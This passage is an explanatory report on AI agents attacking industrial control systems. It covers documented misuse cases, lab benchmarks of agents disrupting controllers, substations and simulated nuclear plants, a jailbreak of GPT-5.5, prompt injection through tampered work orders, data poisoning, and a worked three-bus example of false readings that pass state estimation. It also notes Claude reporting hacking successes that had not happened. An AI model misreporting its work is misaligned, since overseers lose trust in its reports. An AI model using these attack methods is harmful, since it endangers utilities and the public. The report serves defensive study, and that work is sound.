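AI could greatly increase the number of attacks by showing intruders which computers matter, even if nobody invents a new technique. Suppose 1,000 intruders a year get into the office networks of utilities, and 2% of them go looking for control systems, making 20 attempts. If AI points out the control systems to all of them and 20% decide to try, there are 200 attempts. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has published real ones.

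Even if AI only makes attackers faster, that can have a similar effect. Suppose a utility usually notices intruders after three days. An intruder who needs a week to find the control systems would usually be noticed first, but one whose AI finds them within hours, as Claude did in Monterrey, would not.

Attackers can also do harm without the last kind of knowledge, as the attacks on American water systems in July 2026 showed. The shortage of experts protected plants against carefully planned destruction such as Stuxnet, but it gave little protection against crude attacks like those on the water systems.

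None of the documented cases shows AI replacing that deeper expertise. A spy can check in seconds whether a password from Claude works, but an attacker can't easily check Claude's plan for wrecking a turbine without a similar turbine to practise on. Testing the plan on the real one may expose the intrusion. The Triton attackers were specialists, and a mistake in their software still exposed them. Claude's tendency to report successes that hadn't happened would make such mistakes more likely.

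Attackers also still need skill to organise AI agents. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out for their ability to coordinate AI and other tools in an attack, rather than for their technical knowledge. The need for this skill offers some protection, but probably not for long, because anyone can now download free software that does much of the coordination.

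The cases show at most that AI has made industrial systems easier for ordinary hackers to find and communicate with. None shows that AI has taught anyone how to wreck a plant.

The cases may also understate the problem. Anthropic found no hacking by criminals or spies with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards, so the known attacks used weaker models than the best available. Investigators learned about most of these intruders because the intruders either used an AI service where the company could observe them or left their own files exposed. A careful attacker running a freely available model on private computers would have been much harder to discover.

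## How well can AI agents cause physical effects in tests?

Researchers can safely test in a laboratory whether an AI agent can work out how to disrupt a physical process. In the most informative test so far, agents working on real controllers pushed a simulated process into an abnormal state and kept it there in 75 of 240 runs. The strongest model did this in about four out of five of its runs. However, the agents started with a network connection to the controller, and no operator was watching.

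### From access to a lasting effect

Suppose an intruder's agent has reached the PLC in the water company's pump house and sends it a new value, which the PLC accepts. The program may never use that value, so the pump carries on as before. The PLC may calculate that variable itself and overwrite the agent's value on its next scan, a fraction of a second later. Or the pump may start when it shouldn't, and the water rises until the high-level protection stops the pump. The tank overflows only if the change affects the pump, lasts long enough and gets past the protection.

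All of these cases would count as successes if the test ended when the PLC accepted the value. Recording only whether the tank overflowed would give the right answer but wouldn't show why the other attempts failed.

Human attackers have the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) looks at about forty attacks on industrial organisations and argues that, in the few that reached machinery, the result depended on whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it.

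### PLCBench: real controllers and simulated tanks

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured each of these steps separately. It used hardware in the loop, meaning that real controllers ran a simulated physical process. The controllers were four commercial PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. About ten times a second, a computer sent each PLC simulated sensor readings, and the PLC sent back its commands for the pumps, valves or heaters.

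The team tested five models: GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7. Each model tried every combination of four PLCs and four processes three times, for 240 runs in total.

An agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live readings from the process. It didn't know how that make of PLC communicates, what the PLC's program did or where it stored each value in memory. The agent had 100 actions and one hour to work this out.

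The team first ran every combination for an hour without an agent, to make sure the process didn't drift into the harmful state by itself. They also ran a script, written with full knowledge of the set-up, to confirm that the goal was achievable. They scored the agents from separate records of the network traffic, the PLC and the process, and ignored the agents' own claims. That was sensible, since Claude sometimes reported false successes in the GTG-1002 espionage case.

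| Stage | What the agent had achieved | Runs, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Found the PLC's service on the network | 191 |
| Reading | Obtained valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Accepted change | Sent a value that the PLC accepted | 141 |
| Relevant change | Changed a value that the control loop uses | 137 |
| Disruption | Caused an abnormal state that lasted 5 seconds | 115 |
| Lasting effect | Held the full goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

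In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the agent had a lasting effect in 31.3% of runs. The success rate would have been 59% if they had counted every accepted change. In 98 runs the agent never got a valid reading from the PLC, and in another 62 it changed a relevant value but couldn't keep the process in the goal state. Only five runs failed between those two points, so on these controllers an agent that could read data could almost always change the process too.

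### One model did half the damage

GPT-5.5 held the goal in 38 of its 48 runs, or 79%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. The overall figure of 31.3% therefore averages one high score and four much lower ones, and it depends on which models the team picked. The team also counted refusals as failures, so a low score may partly reflect a model's unwillingness to attack.

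GPT-5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once with every combination of PLC and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts with only nine of the sixteen.

Attackers can try again, so it matters whether failures are bad luck or something the agent can't overcome. If every run had an independent 31.3% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success about 68% of the time:

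$$1 - (1 - 0.313)^3 \approx 0.68$$

At least one of the three attempts succeeded in 38 of the 80 combinations of model, PLC and process (48%). Repeating the attempt helped less than the formula predicts because some models failed every time with certain PLCs. An attacker using such a model would gain more by switching to a better one than by trying again.

### Communicating with the controller

Whether a run succeeded often depended on the make of PLC. All 60 runs on the Siemens controller and 58 of the 60 on the Schneider got a valid reading. Every agent found the Beckhoff controller's service, but only 12 runs got data from it. Only 12 runs found the Mitsubishi controller's service. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got a reading from either of these two controllers.

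To see how much this mattered, the team ran the same four processes on a software controller that communicated in one common way. All 60 runs changed a relevant value, compared with 57% of runs on the physical PLCs.

This is little reassurance for owners of Beckhoff or Mitsubishi equipment. GPT-5.5 still achieved a lasting effect in 9 of its 12 runs on the Beckhoff controller and 6 of 12 on the Mitsubishi. Zhou and colleagues tested only one controller of each make, so they can't tell whether the difficulty came from the communication protocol, the device or the software available to the agents. They think unfamiliar equipment slows an agent down, but warn against treating it as a security measure.

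### Understanding the process

Once an agent had changed a relevant value, its chances depended on how complicated the process was.

| Simulated process | Goal to hold for 30 seconds | Runs with a relevant change | Runs that held the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One water tank | Level above 85% | 34 | 25 (74%) |
| Heater | Temperature above 130°C | 36 | 20 (56%) |
| Heated tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | 34 | 19 (56%) |
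| Four connected tanks | One upper tank above 85%, the other between 45% and 60% | 33 | 11 (33%) |

In the four-tank process, water from the upper tanks drains into the lower ones and the PLC keeps adjusting both pumps, so a change meant for one tank soon affects others. Of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value in this process, 14 did not produce even a five-second disturbance. With the heater and the heated tank, the agents usually caused a disturbance but often couldn't maintain it, because the PLC's protective logic pushed the process back toward normal.

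GPT-5.5 held the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other four models together did so in 37 of 97. So one model could work out for itself, in the laboratory, how to cause harm, by changing a value, watching how the process responded and trying again. No AI is known to have supplied that knowledge in a real attack.

Extra readings from inside the process and the control loop also helped agents. In 90 matched runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, the share of agents that turned a relevant change into a lasting effect rose from 44% to 64% with these readings. The readings made no difference to finding and reading the PLC, which these agents had already mastered. A utility that treats its live process readings as harmless may therefore be helping an intruder.

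### What PLCBench leaves out

PLCBench covers only the last part of an attack. The agents didn't have to get into the plant's network, and the team had set up the controllers to accept changes. Nobody acted as an operator, and the study didn't examine damage to equipment or effects on the rest of a plant.

The test had no separate safety instrumented system, but each PLC ran protective logic in the same program that controlled the process. In the single tank, for example, this logic closed the inlet and opened the drain at 90%. The agent's goal was to keep the level above 85%, so it could succeed without triggering the protection. Likewise, the heater's goal was 130°C and its protection acted above 135°C. Zhou and colleagues present this as a weakness in the protective logic, which it may be, but they also chose the thresholds for "harm", and a real tank that stays at 86% for half a minute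 hasn't spilled any water.

The simulated processes were also simple and fast. Every tenth of a second, the computer worked out the new level of the single tank like this:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L + 0.1 \times (q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})$$

*L* is the water level as a percentage of the tank's capacity, and the two *q*s are the flows in and out, in percentage points per second. With the inlet open and the drain closed, 5 points a second flow in and 0.5 leak out. The tank starts half full, so it takes about eight seconds (35 ÷ 4.5) to reach 85%.

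The water company's tank takes hours to fill. An agent in PLCBench learned within seconds whether an idea had worked and could test dozens of ideas in the hour it had. At the real tank, it might wait hours for each result, which would also give the operator hours to notice. An intruder who stayed for weeks could still run many experiments, but the PLCBench results probably apply better to fast processes, where operators have little time to respond.

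### CritBench: digital substations

In a digital substation, the devices that protect and control the equipment exchange measurements and commands over a computer network. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks about such substations. In 30 tasks, the agent analysed files describing a substation's layout and devices. In another 30, it received recordings of network traffic. The remaining 21 were live tasks in which it had to interact with a software version of a substation device, for example by opening a circuit breaker.

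GPT-5.1 solved 86% of the tasks overall, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 solved 77%, and the small GPT-5 nano solved 43%. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.) All the models were good at reading files. Live tasks were harder, and the results depended heavily on whether the agent had tools made for substation protocols:

| Model | Live tasks solved without special tools | Live tasks solved with them |
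|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 40% | 57% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 | 26% | 82% |

Keppler and colleagues also write that agents did badly at the most harmful live tasks, such as disabling a protective function. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's 98%, unless most of the failures came from the other models and from runs without the tools.

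A success in CritBench is weaker evidence that an agent can cause physical effects than a success in PLCBench, because the CritBench "breaker" is only a value in a program. Opening it never overloads another line or cuts anyone's supply. In PLCBench, the closest equivalent to a CritBench success is a relevant change, which 137 runs achieved, compared with 75 that had a lasting effect.

The benefit of the tools may matter more than the scores, because an attacker has to build such tools only once and weaker models can then use them. With the tools, four of the five models solved over three quarters of the live tasks, although only GPT-5.1 had solved more than half without them.

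### Cooling Tower: getting to the control system

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can complete longer, multi-step attacks on networks built with deliberate weaknesses, called cyber ranges. One range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that this is weak evidence of how well the model can attack OT, because the model got stuck on the range's office-style IT sections. GPT-5.5 had the same trouble, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

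In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed AISI's other range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10.

AISI gives the agent initial access to the network. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so a model that succeeds in 3 could easily have a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

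GPT-5.5's results show how much the starting point matters. It couldn't get past the IT steps in Cooling Tower, but it was by far the best model in PLCBench, where it started with a direct connection to the controller. If a company keeps its controllers off the internet and separate from its office network, an intruder's agent has to get through the kind of IT steps that GPT-5.5 failed.

### A robotic arm in Virginia

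The consultancy Booz Allen built a more realistic test factory in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The test factory had hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm, divided into separate network zones as in a working plant. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reported in October that AI models had achieved all eight of the company's attack objectives. For the last objective, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

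The company told the models which ranges of network addresses to examine but gave them no plant documents or advice about OT. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaking through the outer defences to acting in the zone that contains the controllers. Firewalls, separated networks and security software slowed the models or raised alerts. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a setting on another device prevented a model from starting a motor, but the models often found another way.

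The laboratory had real moving machinery, which PLCBench and CritBench lacked. But the rules required a person to approve any physical action in advance, so the arm's movement doesn't show an agent causing a physical effect on its own. Moving the arm is also much easier than breaking it or hurting somebody with it. The report gives no success rate for repeated attempts and doesn't name the models. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells OT security services, which its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises.

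The models relied mostly on default passwords and the equipment's ordinary functions, which a skilled engineer could also have used. Their advantage was speed, since one run combined work that would normally take several specialists days to do.

### Frenos: plans that nobody carried out

The highest success rates come from the test that required the least action, in which the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, including water and power. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of the ten produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts.

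Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, 13,884 tested single decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan and 576 were simulated runs. The models were told the target, the access they could assume, the actions available and the goal. They had to put the actions in a workable order, and Frenos checked in a simulation whether the plan would reach the goal. Nobody carried out the plans on real equipment.

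Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives more of the scores:

| Type of model | Share of plans that worked |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

No frontier model scored between 32% and 89%. A gap that wide between leading models is odd, and it might have arisen because some of them refused to plan attacks. Frenos hasn't named the models, so outsiders can't retest them to check.

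Frenos said the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. It also said the study doesn't show that AI can choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. But Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better software would have raised the scores.

Like Booz Allen, Frenos benefits when utilities are worried. Frenos (2026) describes its product as a platform for simulated OT penetration testing, which looks for routes an attacker could take through a plant's networks. The test resembles that product, so Frenos has relevant expertise, but the resemblance is also another reason for an independent team to repeat the study.

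### Comparing the tests

| Test | Starting access | Realism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues | Network connection to the PLC | Real PLCs, simple simulated processes, protective logic in the PLC, no operators | Lasting effect in 75 of 240 runs; GPT-5.5 in 38 of 48 |
| CritBench, Keppler and colleagues | Files, recorded traffic or a connection to a device | Software devices, no physical process | GPT-5.1 solved 86% of tasks |
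| Cooling Tower, AISI | Foothold in the network | Simulated network, no defenders | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Booz Allen's laboratory, Help Net Security | Network address ranges | Real equipment and some defences; a person approved physical actions | All eight objectives achieved; no success rate |
| Frenos, Sabin | Target information and assumed access | Plans checked in simulation | Three models at about 90%, seven much lower |

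Together, the tests cover most of the route from an office network to a machine, and at least one model has completed each part. No agent in the tests got into a defended plant from outside and caused lasting damage there without a person's help.

Multiplying Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 by GPT-5.5's 38 in 48, which gives about 24%, is not a meaningful way to estimate success over the whole route, because the two models attacked different systems and neither faced an opponent. A real intruder might do worse if somebody noticed the attack, or better if a small utility had left its controller on the internet, with no office network to cross.

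The comparison does support ranking the tasks by difficulty. Planning an attack from a full description was easy for the best models. Once an agent could communicate with a controller, changing a value on it was also fairly easy. Keeping a process in a harmful state was harder for most models, especially when several parts of the process affected one another. Only GPT-5.5 did this consistently, and those processes were much simpler than a refinery.

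The largest gap in the evidence is how agents would perform against human defenders. Staff with backups quickly restored equipment at the smaller Polish heat plant and in Braham, but the PLCBench agents faced no such staff. AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges. The US government is building test facilities too. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a system for evaluating language models and agents in power systems and OT. Defenders can also use agents to rehearse attacks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant.

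### When could more attackers use such agents?

The strongest models in these tests run on their developers' computers, so the developers can refuse requests and ban users, though imperfectly. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made GPT-5.5 comply with every malicious hacking request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has since updated the safeguards.

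Open-weight models lack even that protection, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model in private. But these models were clearly weaker in the tests. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro held the goal in only 10% of its PLCBench runs.

Open-weight models may soon catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, so if the same lag applied to attacks on controllers, a freely available model of similar skill would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview made. The estimate is also based on general hacking skill, and the PLCBench results suggest that controlling a physical process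 is a separate skill, which open models could take longer to acquire.

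## How can an AI agent that runs infrastructure fail or be manipulated?

An operator's AI agent can do harm even when no one attacks it. It may invent a number, rely on outdated records, answer too late or send a valid command without foreseeing the consequences. Attackers can also manipulate it by planting text for it to read, falsifying its measurements, corrupting its training data or compromising its supplier. Almost all the evidence of these failures and attacks comes from simulations.

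Operators may not be able to tell whether an agent has failed or been manipulated. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, points out that a wrong setting looks the same whether somebody entered it by accident or on purpose. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant mistook an attack for a contractor's error. The cause still matters because an accidental error is often harmless, while an attacker can choose the error that does the most damage and try again if it fails.

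### Invented numbers and the wrong study

A language model can write a plausible number without calculating it. Rojas and colleagues asked one to schedule the charging of electric cars. Working alone, the model left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much requested energy undelivered as an agent that passed the calculation to an optimisation program. An invented voltage limit would be more serious than an undercharged car, because it could lead an operator to overload equipment. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

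A trusted program solves the problem only if the agent picks the right one. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, tested an agent that studies requests to connect new equipment to the grid. In 50 scenarios, it always extracted the details of the request correctly but chose the right tool only 84% of the time. If an engineer asks whether the grid would stay stable after a short circuit and the agent studies normal conditions instead, every number in its report could be correct without answering the question. The agent used DeepSeek-V3, now an old model, so newer ones may choose better.

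### Valid commands with bad consequences

Grid software usually checks that a command has the right format, names a real piece of equipment and uses an allowed value. A command can pass all these checks and still be dangerous. For example, an agent might disconnect a line so that a crew can repair it, without working out that the line's power will shift to a neighbouring line and overload it. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) calls this failure "action blindness".

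Rafy generated 1,000 commands for a simulated 14-bus grid, and 461 of them were unsafe. A format check stopped none of the unsafe commands. If carried out, 330 would have overloaded a line or transformer, 66 would have split the grid into separate pieces, and 65 would have cut off too much demand.

These numbers show that a format check doesn't protect against this kind of error. They don't measure how often a language model makes such mistakes, because Rafy used a random program in place of a model and set in advance how often it would pick an unsafe command.

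### When the plant has changed

A model learns from past data, so it can become less accurate when the process changes, which engineers call drift. If a water company replaces a pump, a model that learned how much current the old one drew may wrongly report the new pump as faulty. It may also miss real wear, because its training data doesn't include examples of wear on the new pump.

Agents that calculate from written records have a similar weakness, since the records may no longer match the equipment. In Rafy's simulation, a safety check calculated the effect of each command before releasing it. When the power lines could carry 20% less than the records showed, the check let through 30% of the unsafe commands. It let through under 6% when demand measurements were wrong by up to 20%.

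Xia studied the same problem on a simulated local power network with 123 buses and 26 solar sites. The operator limits how much power the sites may export, because too much pushes the voltage above its legal or technical limit. Owners ask to export more, an agent or an operator proposes an answer, and an automatic check uses a computer model of the network to calculate the resulting voltage.

The check approved 3% of unsafe requests when the records were correct. Local networks carry power on three sets of wires, called phases, and a small solar site usually connects to only one. When the records listed a site on the wrong phase, the check calculated the voltage rise on the wrong wires and approved 42% of unsafe requests. When a line had 60% more impedance than the records showed, it approved 24%.

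Xia also had three Claude models decide on requests when the records listed the wrong phase. Out of 23 unsafe requests, Haiku 5.5 caused a voltage violation in four, Sonnet 5.5 in one and Opus 5.5 in none. These numbers are small, so the differences between models may be due to chance. Xia chose requests that would bring the voltage close to the limit, so an ordinary day's requests would probably cause fewer violations.

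### Answers that arrive too late

CISA and its partners warn that running AI in the cloud can delay its answers. They don't report any plant where this has happened, but the Iberian blackout shows that a few seconds can matter on a power grid.

Suppose an agent had started planning a response when generation in Badajoz disconnected, and had taken five seconds, about as long as the fastest reliable model in the Grid-Agent experiments. Before it finished, more generation would have disconnected and Spain and Portugal would have begun to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, so its plan would have been based on outdated grid conditions.

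A late command can be worse than none. Disconnecting a shunt reactor raises the voltage, which helps when the voltage is low but does harm if it has become too high by the time the command takes effect.

### Operators who lose manual skill

CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skill as a risk but give no measurements, so it's unclear how quickly the skill is lost or how much practice would prevent this.

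Operators who rely on an agent may never learn to run the system without it. Crews in Ukraine and Minnesota had to run equipment by hand when attackers disrupted their controls. For example, if the water company's agent has chosen the set points every night for five years, an operator who joined three years ago has only ever approved its proposals. If an attack then forces the company to disconnect the agent, that operator has to plan a night's pumping for the first time during an emergency.

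Lost skill also makes human approval a weaker safeguard even before an emergency, because someone who has never planned the pumping has little basis for rejecting a bad plan.

### Instructions hidden in tickets and manuals

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's request and the documents it looks up as one stream of text. Developers have no reliable way to make a model treat some of that text as instructions and the rest only as information. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it may therefore be able to influence what it does.

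In a control room, that text could be in a maintenance ticket, a vendor's manual or a note attached to an alarm. Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order with an instruction for an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a fault code. The attacker would need access to the work order system, which is usually open to more people than the grid's controls are.

Such attacks often work on agents in other jobs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites tests in which the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models with several tools, and 50 to 80% of the time against programming assistants. *NetInjectBench* (2026) covers agents that manage computer networks, which is closer to control-room work. Its planted texts include false approvals, invented emergencies and messages that appear to come from a vendor. Neither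 source tested agents that control physical equipment, so success rates in a plant might be quite different.

Planted text can manipulate an agent without requesting anything obviously dangerous. In some of Xia's tests, an attacker falsified the readings from solar sites and added a note saying that no verification was needed. Of 29 unsafe requests, Haiku approved two in full without checking any independent meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place, while the note didn't sway Opus.

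### NRT-Bench: a nuclear control room under pressure

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents respond to an attacker who keeps pressuring them throughout a conversation. Five copies of a language model ran a simulated nuclear power plant. One commanded the team, two operated the reactor and turbine sides, one did minor work in the field, and one gave independent safety advice. A simple program standing in for a human supervisor had to approve more serious actions.

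The attacker was another language model, which could send messages in four roles:

- an outsider, such as somebody sending a regulatory notice
- a person pretending to be a manager or maintenance worker
- a supplier sending advice or a revised procedure
- a compromised AI assistant that the operators might consult

The attacker had up to ten turns. After each one, it received a short summary of the effect and could adjust its next message. The attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, the basic conditions for keeping a nuclear plant safe. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, so the result didn't depend on anyone's judgment of the models' text.

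Lee and colleagues first let the attacker write new messages against two of the models, in about 574 sessions each. They then replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models, with the attacker's messages unchanged.

| Model running the plant | Attacks that succeeded, new messages | Attacks that succeeded, recorded messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
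| Qwen3.5 35B | Not tested | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% |

The new messages probably did better because the attacker could react to each model's behaviour, although the way the recorded sessions were selected may also have contributed to the difference. Haiku had the best result against recorded attacks but did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new ones. A utility that compared models only with recorded attacks might choose the wrong one.

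Among the new attacks, pretending to have authority worked best, succeeding in 38% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 54% against Haiku. The models also tended to fail against different attacks. Of the 149 recorded attacks, 50 defeated at least one model, but 37 of those defeated only one and none defeated all four.

The simulator works in text and doesn't reproduce a reactor's physics, so these results aren't estimates of the chance of a nuclear accident. Lee and colleagues tested small models, each with a single random seed. Larger models might resist better, as Opus did in Xia's tests.

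### False readings that fit perfectly

An attacker can also leave the agent's instructions alone and falsify its measurements. Control centres already expect some meters to be wrong, so they compare the readings with one another in a calculation known as state estimation. It uses this equation:

$$z = Hx + e$$

- *z* is the list of meter readings.
- *x* is the state of the grid, a shorter list of numbers from which engineers can work out everything else. In the simplified model here, these are the phase angles of the voltage at each bus.
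- *H* is a table of numbers that describes how the grid is connected. For any state, *Hx* gives the readings that perfect meters would show.
- *e* is the meters' ordinary errors.

The software looks for the state that fits the readings best, written *x̂*. It then measures how far the real readings are from the ones that this state would produce:

$$r = \lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$$

If *r*, the residual, is above a set threshold, the software concludes that some readings are bad and tries to find and remove them.

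Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this test has a blind spot. Suppose an attacker adds false amounts to the readings, and those amounts have the form *Hc*, where *c* is any change in the state. The control centre then receives:

$$z + Hc = H(x + c) + e$$

The false readings are exactly what uncompromised meters would send if the grid were in the state *x + c*. The software's estimate moves by *c*, but the residual stays the same, so if the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is.

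A grid with three buses, A, B and C, shows why. Identical lines join the buses in a triangle. The line from A to B carries 30 megawatts, B to C carries 20, and A to C carries 50. On such a grid, the flow from A to C always equals the sum of the other two. Suppose the line from A to C can safely carry only 40 megawatts, and an attacker wants to hide the overload.

| Readings, in megawatts | A to B | B to C | A to C | Do they fit? |
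|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 30 | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| One false reading | 30 | 20 | 30 | No, the best fit misses each meter by about 7 |
| Two matching false readings | 10 | 20 | 30 | Yes, perfectly |

In the last row, an agent or operator would see a line with room to spare and might send more power down it.

The attacker must do two difficult things. The first is to learn *H*, the matrix that relates the grid's state to its meter readings. *H* depends on how the lines are connected and on their electrical properties. It changes whenever a crew takes a line out for maintenance or equipment fails, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The second is to change several readings together, either at the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or before the data reach the estimation software. However, in a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu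 and colleagues usually needed to change only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one part of the estimated state.

The proof also uses a simplified model of power flow that becomes less accurate on large grids. A false estimate does harm only if somebody acts on it. Liu and colleagues note that an experienced operator might see that something is wrong, but there may be no such operator if an agent adjusts the grid alone.

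### How protected meters help

Protecting certain meters from tampering rules out some false readings. Suppose the meter from A to C is protected. The attacker can still raise the reading from A to B by 10 and lower the one from B to C by 10, because their sum still matches the reading from A to C. If the meter from A to B is protected as well, any change to the reading from B to C makes the sum wrong.

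The hidden attack becomes impossible when the protected meters could determine the whole state by themselves, because the only *c* that leaves all their readings unchanged is then zero. That takes at least one protected meter for each unknown number in the state, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters on the larger grid. Protecting that many would be expensive.

Xia tried a less demanding approach, checking independent meters only where a particular decision would have the most effect. When an attacker falsified the data from all the solar sites, the ordinary check, which used the same data, approved 95% of unsafe requests. Xia then added a check that took voltage readings from four smart meters on a separate channel and calculated whether the request would push those readings over the limit. Together with a small trial step before each full change, this check cut approvals of unsafe requests to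 3.1%.

The new check added protection but also rejected 22% of safe requests. All of these were within 1% of the voltage limit, so the check would probably reject a smaller share of safe requests on a network that operates further from its limit.

How the software used the readings also mattered. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimation, the false solar data outweighed them. Estimation approved 32% of unsafe requests and a direct check approved 8%, with both methods set to reject a similar share of safe requests.

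Even this check originally relied on one number from the solar sites, their present output, to predict how much the voltage would rise. An attacker who falsified that number got 87% of unsafe requests approved. Xia changed the check to use the limits the operator had set, and attacks designed to beat the new version succeeded 20% of the time. All of this assumes that the attacker can't also reach the smart meters.

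The Claude models did better than Xia expected. Reading the smart meters was optional, but they did it in 89 to 100% of cases. Without the misleading note, they faced 174 unsafe requests based on false data and caused no violations. They were also cautious with safe requests, releasing only 68 to 76% of the solar power they could have allowed.

### Poisoned data and compromised suppliers

False data can also do harm later, if a company uses it to train a model. If an intruder gets into the water company's archive and relabels the weeks before past pump failures as normal operation, a model trained on that archive may learn to ignore the warning signs. Removing the intruder doesn't undo this data poisoning. The company also has to find the false records and retrain the model. Grid-Agent saves its solved cases as training material, so one manipulated case could affect later decisions in a similar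 system.

CISA and its partners warn that poisoning can be accidental as well as deliberate, but they give no example from a plant. An attacker would need months of access and some luck, since the company might test the model and notice that it misses faults. An intruder who is already inside would often find it simpler to change a set point.

An attacker who compromises a supplier could affect many plants at once. The AI in a vendor's OT devices may run on another company's computers. CISA and its partners warn that customers may not know which outside connections a product makes. They also point out that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government's orders, so it could act against a customer without being hacked.

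Weaknesses in suppliers' systems are better documented than attacks through their AI. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 security flaws in the products and cloud services of three large makers of solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. The flaws could have let an attacker take over whole fleets of inverters. If an agent relies on such a service for its data, an intruder in that service can remotely falsify readings from many sites.

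A supplier can also cause problems unintentionally. In Trashchenkov's tests, one model's score depended heavily on the program that managed its tools. A supplier's routine update might change an agent's behaviour just as much, and the plant's operators might not know about it.

### Why stolen engineering data helps

Most of these attacks require information about the particular plant. An attacker has to know how the grid is connected in order to make false readings fit. Knowing the names of the equipment and the usual wording helps an attacker write a convincing work order. An attacker also needs to know which line is already heavily loaded, or which valve protects a tank, to choose a harmful command.

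Network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents contain much of the information an attacker needs, and companies may copy them to new places when they install AI. An agent that answers engineers' questions needs access to manuals and diagrams, so an intruder who takes over the agent may be able to ask it the same questions. Live readings are also useful to an attacker. In PLCBench, agents did more lasting harm when they had extra readings. CISA and its partners add that a model trained on such readings may retain traces of them long after the company would otherwise have deleted them.

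Some stolen data go out of date. A two-year-old grid diagram would still show which substation supplies a hospital, but it probably wouldn't let an attacker falsify the grid's readings without detection, because crews have switched and replaced lines since then.

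## What keeps a bad decision from reaching the equipment?

A bad command has to get past several barriers before it can do damage, but each barrier misses some bad commands. Suppose two transmission lines run side by side from a power station to a town. Each can safely carry 100 megawatts and is now carrying 60. An AI agent reads a work order for line 2 and decides to open the line, which means disconnecting it. Line 1 would then have to carry all 120 megawatts the town needs.

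Most of the barriers work the same way whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker wrote the work order.

| Barrier | What it does with the command | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No write access | The agent can only recommend opening the line | An operator follows the bad advice |
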